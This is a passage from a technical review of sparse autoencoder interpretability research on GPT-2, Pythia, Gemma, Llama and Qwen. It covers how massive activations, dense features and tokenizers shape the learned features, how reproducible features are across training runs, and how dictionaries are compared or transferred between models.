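This happens because an SAE can reconstruct the same PC1 component in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (60, 0, 0). One SAE might use two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with a value of 50. They add up to (60, 0, 0) because their second components cancel. Another SAE might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which work equally well, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with either feature in the first pair.

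The example also shows why such features seem important. Removing one feature from the first pair leaves (30, 40, 0) or (30, −40, 0), which adds a large error in a dimension unrelated to the original activation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature outside PC1, they reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage from removing the whole feature in GPT-2, Qwen and two of the Pythia models. A feature can therefore score high on importance because it was cancelling another feature rather than because it represents something the model needs.

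Whether this happens depends on the sparsity penalty. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't favour a single feature along PC1 over a cancelling pair. An L1 penalty favours the single feature, because its value in the example is 60, while the pair's values sum to 100. With a ReLU and L1 recipe, 95 to 100 per cent of the top 50 features recurred in every model tested. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all showed the instability in models with a PC1 share above 0.93, but none did in Gemma.

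Adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised recurrence from 6 to 95 per cent and barely changed L0 or reconstruction. But nearly three-quarters of the top 50 features still pointed partly along PC1. The penalty makes separate runs represent PC1 more consistently, which doesn't mean the features are more meaningful.

Delisle and Tan's main fix, bypass, subtracts the PC1 component from each activation, trains the SAE on the rest and adds the component back to the reconstruction. This also reduces content error, by 34 per cent in Qwen but by less than 5 per cent in the other models. For an existing dictionary, one can exclude features that point partly along PC1 from the importance ranking. This removes at most 4 per cent of the working features, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 recur.

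Leaving out PC1 features affects the comparison between GPT-2 and Gemma. In one test, Delisle and Tan edited five of the top 50 features to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2 but worked 65 per cent of the time in Gemma 2 2B. Without PC1 features, GPT-2's success rate rose to 9 per cent, or 49 per cent with edits twice as strong, compared with 79 per cent for Gemma at that strength. Much of the apparent gap came from the choice of features and the strength of the edits.

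### Signals that carry little content but do real work

GPT-2 relies on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 component with the overall average, the model's loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. Replacing the component with its average at the same position in the text gave a loss of 3.933, so PC1 contains almost nothing about the particular text. Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models show the same pattern. In Qwen, the position average still raises the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so its PC1 also varies with the text in ways that affect its predictions.

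Researchers disagree about whether language models need attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing the sink made models worse, but moderately weakening it improved them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that they could suppress either massive activations or sinks without harming language modelling. Both results could be right, since a model may come to depend on a mechanism that a model with a different design would not need.

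Dense features, which fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, are hard to interpret from the text on which they fire. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether they are just a product of SAE training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features did not have this effect, so the density seems to come from the language model.

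Many dense features form pairs with nearly opposite directions. Feature values can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found such pairs in GPT-2 and Gemma, using TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. In Gemma, one pair mostly reconstructs the first principal component.

Some dense features in Gemma have identifiable roles besides tracking position. In early layers, some respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than function words. Near the output, others promote next tokens that start with a particular letter.

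Other features affect how confident the model is. They lengthen the activation vector in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. The final normalisation then shrinks everything else, which brings the scores of possible next tokens closer together. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets 88 per cent of their combined probability, but if normalisation halves the scores, it gets only 73 per cent. Ablating one pair of these features made Gemma's predictions more confident, and holding the normalisation factor fixed made this effect much weaker.

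Another group of features may not have one fixed meaning. In one Gemma text, a pair of opposite features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When the researchers steered with such pairs, a language model judge could usually tell which of the two topics from the same text the output matched. When the judge was given examples from other texts instead, it called 53 to 80 per cent of cases unclear. These features may track whatever the current topic is, although they could also represent general properties that are hard to describe.

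Gemma Scope 2's penalty on features that fire often complicates comparisons between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 dictionaries. The Gemma 3 dictionaries can lack dense features even if the model has the same dense signals as Gemma 2. For GPT-2, the evidence covers only the opposite pairs, not what they do. Even in Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

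## Features produced by the tokenizer

A language model receives tokens rather than letters, so its activations, and the features of any SAE trained on them, depend on how its tokenizer splits text. GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and Gemma have different vocabularies, so some of their features would differ even if the models were otherwise identical.

### How four tokenizers split one line

All four vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from short symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so common words become single tokens while rare words stay split into several. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are 256 single bytes, 50,000 tokens formed by merges and an end-of-text marker (*Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion*, 2024).

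The tokenizers learned their merges from different text and use different rules to split text before merging. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) describes several of these rules. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll". Most tokenizers don't merge across spaces, so even a pair as common as "New York" can't be one token. The GPT-4 and Llama 3 tokenizers split numbers into groups of three digits, whereas Gemma's splits them into single digits.

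Pythia uses the tokenizer that Black, Biderman and colleagues trained on The Pile (*GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022). It resembles GPT-2's but has tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so indented code takes fewer tokens. It also uses the same token for a word such as "dog" at the start of a text as after a space, whereas GPT-2's tokenizer uses two different tokens.

The table shows how tokenizers split the line of code `year=1337  # antediluvian, à bientôt`, indented by eight spaces. Fixed rules determine only how Llama 3 and Gemma split the number. The other cells describe the likely kind of split, since the exact pieces depend on the learned merges.

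| Part of the line | GPT-2 | Pythia | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight spaces | about one token per space | one token for the run | one token for most or all of the run | one token for most or all of the run |
| 1337 | whole or in pieces, depending on its frequency | whole or in pieces, depending on its frequency | 133, 7 | 1, 3, 3, 7 |
| antediluvian | several pieces | several pieces | several pieces | several pieces, perhaps fewer |
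| à bientôt | short fragments | short fragments | longer pieces | longer pieces or whole words |

These splits can produce different features. A Pythia dictionary can have a feature for the eight-space token, while GPT-2 has to compute the indentation depth from a row of identical tokens. A GPT-2 dictionary can have a single-token feature for any year that is one token, whereas a Gemma feature for 1337 would have to fire on the final 7 and depend on the three digits before it. The split also affects how models add numbers. For the French phrase, GPT-2 is more likely to need features for fragments.

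Altıntaş and colleagues also trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differ only in their tokenizers, which include those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Training an SAE in the same way on each model would directly measure the tokenizer's effect on features. The evidence below comes from models that also differ in many other ways.

### Single-token features and model size

The clearest sign of a tokenizer's vocabulary in an SAE is a single-token feature, which fires on one token and its close variants. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for these among 3.9 million features from six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained for reasoning.

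Their main detector looks at the 20 tokens on which a feature fires most strongly. If v₁ and v₂ are the two highest values, the feature must satisfy

$$\frac{v_1-v_2}{v_1}\ \ge\ 0.3$$

At least 60 per cent of the 20 tokens must also be forms of the same word, and the top token must be a complete word with a space before it. Suppose a feature's two highest values are 10 and 6.5, and 13 of its top 20 tokens are forms of "triangle". The gap is 0.35 and the share is 65 per cent, so the feature passes if its top token is a complete word with a space before it.

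By this rule, the prevalence of single-token features falls from 1.48 per cent in GPT-2 small to 0.47 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Cho and colleagues divide by the width of one layer's dictionary, which makes these percentages larger than shares of all features would be. For GPT-2 small, they divide 364 features from all 12 layers by 24,576. Those 364 features are 0.12 per cent of all 294,912.

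Three models can't establish a trend with size, and GPT-2 differs from the other two in more than size. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries differ from Gemma Scope's in recipe and amount of training data. They also have one feature for every two tokens in the vocabulary, while Gemma's 16K dictionaries have one for every 16 and so have far less room for features that serve a single token.

Gemma 2 2B and 9B make a better comparison because they share a tokenizer and an SAE recipe. Relative dictionary width explains little of the gap between them. Cho and colleagues found that prevalence on GPT-2 grows roughly as the 0.3 power of width. The 9B dictionaries have 4.6 features per residual dimension, compared with 7.1 for 2B, so this rule predicts a fall of about 12 per cent, but the measured fall is 70 per cent.

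The detector is a more serious problem because it rejects any feature that responds equally strongly to "triangle" and "triangles", where the gap between the two highest values is zero. It found only one feature in Bloom's layer 8 dictionary. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2024) labelled the first 21 features of the same dictionary by hand. They judged that nine each responded to one token, and six of those tokens were complete words. They estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of the features in Bloom's dictionaries mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

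The complete-word test also removes most candidates. Without it, Cho and colleagues' count for GPT-2 rises from 364 features to 4,227. Many of the extra features probably respond to word fragments, which are at least as much a product of the tokenizer as whole words are.

The main detector finds almost no such features in Llama Scope. Its result for Gemma 2 9B is 46 times higher than for Llama 3.1 8B, although the models are similar in size. Cho and colleagues attribute the near-zero count to Llama Scope's conversion from TopK to JumpReLU, which changes the distribution of feature values. They built another detector that ignores these values and checks whether a feature's direction matches one token's embedding much better than any other. It finds 2,872 features in Llama Scope, or 0.27 per cent of the total.

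Applying this direction-based detector to both Gemma 2 models nearly removes the effect of size. It selects 2,626 features in the 2B model (0.62 per cent of its features) and 3,759 in the 9B model (0.55 per cent). However, it can select at most the top 1 per cent of features in each layer, so it would hide any large difference between the models.

Cho and colleagues report an even steeper decline at layer 0, from 1.35 per cent of features in GPT-2 to 0.50 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 0.01 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. But these figures seem to come from different detection methods. The 0.50 per cent matches the count of 82 features from the direction-based method, which gives 76 features, or 0.46 per cent, in the 9B model.

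Larger models still have features that depend on particular tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that ranked highest for reasoning in Gemma 3 4B and 12B and in the DeepSeek model. Between 30 and 78 per cent of them relied heavily on a few tokens, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

### Why GPT-2's cluster in layer 0

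Of the 364 single-token features in GPT-2 small, 331 are in layer 0 and 17 in layer 1. Gemma 2 2B has no such cluster. By the direction-based count, only 3 per cent of its single-token features are in layer 0, and layers 1 to 4 each have a larger share.

"Layer 0" refers to different places in the two models. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries are trained on the residual stream before each layer, so the layer 0 dictionary can represent only token identity and position. Gemma Scope's residual dictionaries are trained on the stream after each layer, when attention has already mixed in information from other tokens. The cluster in GPT-2 is therefore little evidence of how GPT-2 differs from Gemma. Since GPT-2's layer 0 dictionary receives only token and position information, 331 features out of 24,576 is a surprisingly low count, and another sign that the detector misses many.

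In GPT-2's layer 0, two-thirds of single-token features respond to moderately common tokens, ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 27 per cent of other features. Cho and colleagues suggest that rarer tokens have to share features, while the most common ones, such as function words, depend more on context.

### Ablation results depend on the SAE

Two SAEs can each have a feature for the same word, yet removing that feature can have different effects. Cho and colleagues ablated the features found by their direction-based detector and measured the change in the model's output score for each feature's token. The score fell significantly more than it did for control features in 178 of 208 layers. They measured the score where the feature fires, which is usually on the word itself. Since "triangle" rarely comes straight after "triangle", a lower score there doesn't mean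 that the model's predictions got worse.

They also read the token's rank among possible outputs directly from the ablated layer and checked whether ablation changed the readout in any later layer. In the table, a token counts as keeping its rank if the rank stays within twice its earlier value.

| Language model | SAEs | Tokens that keep their rank | Layers whose ablation changes a later layer | Median change in score |
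|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 70.6% | 25 of 26 | −0.002 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 68.0% | 25 of 25 | −0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 62.1% | 41 of 42 | −0.006 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 90.8% | 24 of 26 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 68.4% | 24 of 25 | −0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 97.7% | 10 of 32 | −0.374 |
| DeepSeek model | Llama Scope | 95.5% | 11 of 32 | −0.003 |

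Cho and colleagues conclude that the SAE family matters more than model size. On Gemma 3 1B, the share of tokens that keep their rank differs by 22 percentage points between two SAE families. Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, both with Gemma Scope SAEs, it differs by 8.5 points. But on Gemma 2 2B, the difference between the same two families is less than 3 points.

Better evidence comes from 627 matched cases on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, in which both SAE families had a feature for the same token in the same layer. Ablating the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers nearly twice as much as ablating the Gemma Scope feature, and it lowered the token's rank by an average of 278 places, compared with 196. The SAE family clearly matters here, though the BatchTopK dictionaries are also twice as wide.

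The contrast with Llama Scope is larger but harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues tested Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek model, although their abstract presents the contrast as a result on the same base model. They call Llama Scope's features locally redundant because the tokens keep their rank when the features are ablated. But on Llama 3.1 8B, ablation lowers the token's score far more than in any other row of the table, which is hard to reconcile with redundancy.

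The activation function alone doesn't seem to explain the differences between families. In a controlled test at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, with equal dictionary widths, JumpReLU features had a larger effect on a token's rank than TopK features. But this result may depend on the measure and the sparsity. For TopK, the average drop in the token's score shrank from 0.152 at k = 25 to 0.036 at k = 100, while for JumpReLU it stayed near 0.04 at every sparsity level.

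The Gemma Scope and BatchTopK SAEs agreed closely on how many later layers a feature affects for 93 per cent of code and maths tokens, but for only 29 per cent of function words. A difference in ablation effects between GPT-2 and Gemma could therefore come from the SAEs alone, especially for function words.

### Giving token identity its own table

If many features only repeat which token is present, an SAE could store that information elsewhere. Dooms and Wilhelm add a lookup table with one learned vector ℓ for each token t in the vocabulary:

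$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b + \ell_t$$

The encoder doesn't use the table, so the features still depend only on the activation. But the decoder now has to reconstruct only how the context changes the activation from what is typical of the token. Each ℓ starts as half the activation the model produces for the token alone after a start marker, and training then adjusts it.

Dooms and Wilhelm trace the problem to the training data. Some short token sequences occur millions of times more often than others, so features for the frequent sequences reduce the total error most. Activations also strongly reflect the current token deep into a model. At every layer they tested, more than a fifth of activations were closer to the activation of their own last token in isolation than to that of any unrelated token. This was true even in a Gemma model with a 256,000-token vocabulary.

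On GPT-2 small, the table gave the same reconstruction quality with about 25 per cent fewer active features, and training reached the ordinary SAE's final quality 6 to 10 times faster. On Pythia-1.4B, the table reduced the increase in loss caused by using the SAE's reconstruction at all three layers tested, including from 7.6 to 4.5 per cent at layer 12 and from 15.5 to 12.1 per cent at layer 20. These SAEs were undertrained, with only 70 million tokens.

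Part of the gain may come from extra capacity. GPT-2's table has 50,257 vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. That is four times the number of features in the dictionary, and L0 doesn't count the vector used at each position. The table also grows with the vocabulary. For Gemma 2 2B, it would have about 590 million parameters, nearly eight times as many as a 16K SAE.

When the table stores token identity, the dictionary learns more features that depend on context. Fewer than 5 per cent of features in these dictionaries fired on any single token in isolation. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (a deep meaning), average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs with the table. Most of the first 25 features in one GPT-2 dictionary still respond to short patterns, such as a number followed by "feet" or "metres", or the word "that" after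 "shown" or "found". But one fires on film plots, and another only if the current token appeared earlier in the text.

### Features for words rebuilt from pieces

A feature for a whole word can also arise when the vocabulary has no token for that word. The model then has to combine the word's pieces, a process called detokenization. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes the result as an "inner lexicon", a store of word representations separate from the tokenizer's vocabulary. Detokenization also extends to multi-word names. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models built a representation of "Beats Music" in their early layers.

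*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced this process in Llama 2 7B by splitting words that normally form one token and comparing the late-layer activation on the last piece with the activation for the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

Busigin and Pinter copied the output of the second attention layer from a successful split into a failed one that ended in the same piece, so any difference between the two had to come from the piece before it. On average, the copying moved the result 53 per cent of the way towards the successful word. When the words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the MLP output closed 53 per cent of the gap. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP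 combines it with the last one.

The same two steps appeared in 12 models from eight families. They took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding and five to ten in models with learned positions, as in GPT-2. Busigin and Pinter conclude that the depth depends on position encoding rather than scale. A word feature that appears later in GPT-2 than in Llama may therefore reflect how the two models encode position. The layer counts may not apply to GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers. Detokenization took at most 30 per cent of the layers in the models studied, which would be fewer than four layers in GPT-2 small.

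Splitting words artificially could also distinguish features that exist because of the tokenizer's vocabulary from features for words that the model reassembles from several tokens. For example, one could run the same model on "table" as a single token and as "ta" followed by "ble". A feature tied to the token should fire only on the single-token version, while a feature for the word should also fire on "ble" once the model has combined the pieces.

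## Whether the same features recur in larger models

Researchers can compare two features within one language model by the cosine similarity of their directions, but they can't compare features from different models this way. A direction has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, and the axes of two models have unrelated meanings even when the models have equal width. Researchers therefore need another way to tell whether a GPT-2 feature also exists in Gemma.

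### Ways to match features between models

Researchers can match features across the two models by running both on the same text, recording each feature's value on every token, and pairing the features whose values correlate most strongly. A correlation of 1 means two features always rise and fall together. This method can miss rare features, since a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens fires only about twice in a sample of 20,000. It also doesn't measure how features affect the model's output, so it can pair two features that fire on the same words even if one promotes the next word and the other suppresses it.

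Correlating feature values token by token also requires both models to split the text in the same way, which GPT-2 and Gemma don't. One could compare whole words instead, for example by taking a feature's value on the last token of each word. But if GPT-2 splits a word into three tokens and a feature has the values 5, 0 and 0 on them, this method records a 0 and misses that the feature was active. Taking the highest value in the word keeps the 5, but it also makes a feature for a word fragment look like a feature for the whole word.

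Other methods compare the arrangement of many features at once. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distances between features within each model, then correlates the two sets of distances by rank. Suppose the distances in one model are 0.3 between Monday and Tuesday, 1.1 between Tuesday and France, and 1.2 between Monday and France. If the same distances in the other model are 0.4, 1.25 and 1.3, their order is the same and the score is 1. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main dimensions of each feature space and finds linear combinations of them that correlate across the paired features. It tolerates stretching that would change the distances, so it can give a higher score than RSA. Both methods need the features to be paired first, and neither shows whether any particular pair is a good match.

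Comparing written explanations avoids the tokenizer problem, but explanations are often too broad to identify a feature. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried pairing features by meaning alone and got good results in only some cases.

The last method, stitching, learns a map from one model's residual stream to the other's. Researchers can then move a feature direction into the other model and test its effect there. A linear map can miss features whose representations in the two models are related nonlinearly, and training the map also requires activations from matching tokens.

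### How often features recur in the same model

Even two SAEs trained on the same language model differ, so any comparison between models needs that difference as a baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

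By this rule, two dictionaries with 32,768 features for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, while two with about 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3.1 8B shared 30 per cent. When nine Pythia dictionaries were compared, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders trained on smaller models tend to share more features between runs, but their comparison doesn't isolate model size. They kept the ratio of features to input dimensions roughly constant, so dictionary width grew with model size. The Llama dictionary is four times as wide as the Pythia-160M one, and widening the dictionary within Pythia-160M also reduced sharing. The training text differed too.

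A feature with no close match in another SAE training run can still be easy to interpret. One Pythia-160M feature fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Evidently, an SAE can learn the citation feature from Pythia-160M, but the second one didn't. Similarly, when a GPT-2 feature seems to be missing from a larger model, the larger model's SAE could simply have failed to learn it.

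The sharing rate also depends on the training recipe and the definition of a match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They counted two features as a match if their decoder directions alone had a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both this looser kind of measure and Paulo and Belrose's stricter one, which makes results easier to compare.

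Some features recur in nearly every run and others in almost none, which the average doesn't show. In the table, a "stable" feature recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and an "unstable" one in at most 5 per cent. All the dictionaries are for layer 7 of GPT-2 small and have the same width.

| Recipe | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
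| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older ReLU recipe gives the most reproducible features but the worst reconstruction. Since Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries use it and most later ones don't, GPT-2 features could look more reproducible than Llama or Qwen features because of the recipe alone. In TopK SAEs, massive activations also destabilize many of the features ranked most important.

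### Subspaces recur where single features do not

Unstable features in GPT-2 mostly respond to the form of words. Gerasimov and colleagues used a language model to explain the features, and 39 per cent of the explanations for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent for stable ones. A typical unstable feature fires on words that start with "wr", while a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88 per cent accuracy from the explanations alone.

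Unstable features also matter less to GPT-2's predictions. They fire less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable features still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more.

Unstable features rarely recur individually, but together they span nearly the same part of the residual stream in every run. This is probably because, as with massive activations, different runs can produce different sets of directions that cover the same region of activation space.

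To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions of the unstable features in one run. These directions described the unstable features in the other runs nearly as well as each run's own main directions did. The researchers also built artificial activations from 80 features in general positions and 20 that shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features in almost every run, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The mechanism can therefore produce instability, though it may not account for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

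Reproducibility also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which automated explanation scores often fail to do. The share of stable features fell sharply in a GPT-2 with random weights. A feature that recurs across runs is therefore more likely to reflect something the model learned than a feature that only has a plausible description.

### What more training data changes

More training data makes features more reproducible, but the gains shrink. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their GPT-2 dictionaries from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared more features when trained for longer.

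SAEs need much less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, however, the share of features in a BatchTopK dictionary that matched the reference was only 2 per cent at 5 million tokens, 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million.

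Most features had a recognisable partner long before they met the strict rule. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings already gave the same partner for 67 per cent of the BatchTopK features. This figure may be too high for SAEs with independent starting weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs for a ReLU dictionary, both features have the same index number, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same weights.

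Two models can have equally good dictionaries that share few features because one SAE was trained on too little data. This is a particular risk in comparisons with the early Pythia dictionaries, which Cunningham and colleagues trained on at most 50 million activations.

### Comparing feature spaces across models

Lan and colleagues compared pairs of models that share a tokenizer, including Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with 9B. They paired each feature with its most strongly correlated feature in the other model. They removed features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept a pair only if the two features shared at least one word among their top five tokens. They also removed cases in which several features had the same partner. These filters typically left about 20 per cent of the pairs.

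For the remaining pairs, Lan and colleagues compared the decoder directions using SVCCA and RSA. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairings. Lan and colleagues had paired the features based only on when they fire, so the agreement between decoder directions is additional evidence that the models organise these features similarly.

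The high scores apply to a subset of features that Lan and colleagues had selected for firing on similar words, and the baseline, random pairing, is easy to beat. The scores therefore don't mean that 70 per cent of the features are the same. The sample for the Gemma models had only 22,500 tokens, so it provides little evidence about rare features.

Groups of features with related meanings were also arranged similarly in different models. Between the middle layers of the two Pythia models, 24 emotion features had an SVCCA score of 0.83 and 32 country features scored 0.72, while random pairings within these groups scored about 0.15. But when Lan and colleagues compared Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, the 21 country features scored 0.39 and their random pairings scored 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

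*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to more layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. With one-to-one pairing, the SVCCA score peaked at 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, and the RSA score peaked at 0.22. SVCCA scores were around 0.35 in early layers and 0.37 near the end of the larger model. Allowing several features to share a partner lowered the SVCCA peak to 0.69.

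Correlating activations ranks the layers differently from SVCCA. After Son and colleagues removed features for punctuation and similar tokens, the average correlation was highest, at 0.74, between layer 22 of the 2B model and layer 39 of the 9B model, but SVCCA ranked layer 39 among the least similar. Features in late layers may fire on the same tokens but have differently arranged directions, so researchers who call two layers similar need to specify in what sense.

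Factors other than model size also affect these scores. Lan and colleagues compared layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct with the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same size and architecture. They kept only 7 per cent of the pairs, and these had an SVCCA score of 0.3, far below the peak for the two Gemma models. The Llama SAEs differed in width and recipe, one of the models had chat training, and the layer was late in the network. Any of these could have lowered the score.

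Son and colleagues suggest that researchers could build interpretability tools on Gemma 2 2B and use them unchanged on the 9B model. Similar feature spaces don't establish this, because a tool may depend on exact directions and thresholds. Moving a whole dictionary from one model to another is a more direct test.

### Moving a dictionary into a larger model

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues trained two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus an offset, between the residual streams of a small and a large model. The map down turns a large-model activation x into Dx + c, and the map up turns a small-model activation h into Uh + e. They trained each map to predict the other model's activation on the same token, and the two maps to undo each other as closely as possible.

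To use the small model's SAE on the large model, one maps the activation down, applies the SAE and maps the reconstruction up. For an SAE that doesn't subtract an offset before encoding, these steps combine into a new SAE:

$$f=\sigma\big((W_{\text{enc}}D)\,x+W_{\text{enc}}c+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x}=(UW_{\text{dec}})\,f+Ub+e$$

A linear map U takes each feature direction d in the small model to Ud in the large one. The resulting SAE requires no training, but all its directions lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model's residual stream. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so a dictionary transferred from the 2B model to the 9B model can't write to at least 1,280 dimensions.

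The table shows how well this worked. Loss measures next-token prediction on web text, and lower is better. "Small into large" means running the early layers of the small model, mapping the result into the large model's space and finishing in the large model. "Down and up" means mapping the large model's activations into the small model's space and back. The original FVU is for the small model's SAE on the small model, and the transferred FVU is for the same SAE moved to the large model.

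| Models | Loss, small | Loss, large | Loss, small into large | Loss, down and up | FVU, original | FVU, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

GPT-2 medium can use GPT-2 small's activations almost as well as GPT-2 small can, with a loss of 3.08 compared with 3.07. It therefore seems able to represent nearly everything in the middle of the smaller model that is relevant to prediction. The other two pairs worked less well, with a higher loss than the small model alone. The difference could be due to stitching depth as well as size, because Chen and colleagues stitched the Gemma models at about three-quarters of their depth and the other models nearer the middle.

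The transferred dictionaries were clearly worse than the originals. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing dimensions, but those explain little of the drop in quality in GPT-2. Mapping GPT-2 medium's activations into GPT-2 small's space and back raises GPT-2 medium's loss by only 0.04, while using the transferred SAE raises it by 0.96. The smaller space can hold most of the information GPT-2 medium needs, but GPT-2 small's features reconstruct it poorly. Son and colleagues' proposal to reuse tools unchanged therefore looks too optimistic for whole dictionaries.

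### How much compute the transfer saves

A transferred dictionary is still a good starting point for training a new one. When Chen and colleagues started from the Pythia-70M dictionary instead of random weights, they needed 30 to 50 per cent less compute to reach about 90 per cent of variance explained on Pythia-160M. This figure includes the compute used to train the maps, which was about 1 per cent of that needed for a full SAE training run.

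The transfer saves compute only if the small model's SAE already exists. Training the Pythia-70M SAE took about 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 12 × 10¹⁶ for Pythia-160M. Even if the transfer halves the Pythia-160M figure, the two SAEs together take 14.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is more than training the larger one from scratch. The estimate also leaves out the compute needed to run the language models to produce the activations.

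The advantage of starting from a transferred dictionary may shrink in longer training runs, because reconstruction error falls more slowly from that start. Chen and colleagues fitted approximate power laws to the error and found smaller exponents with the transferred start (0.14 compared with 0.16 for Pythia, and 0.10 compared with 0.15 for GPT-2). Transferred dictionaries also inherit dead features from the original, although Chen and colleagues suggest that an auxiliary loss could fix this.

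### Which features transfer well

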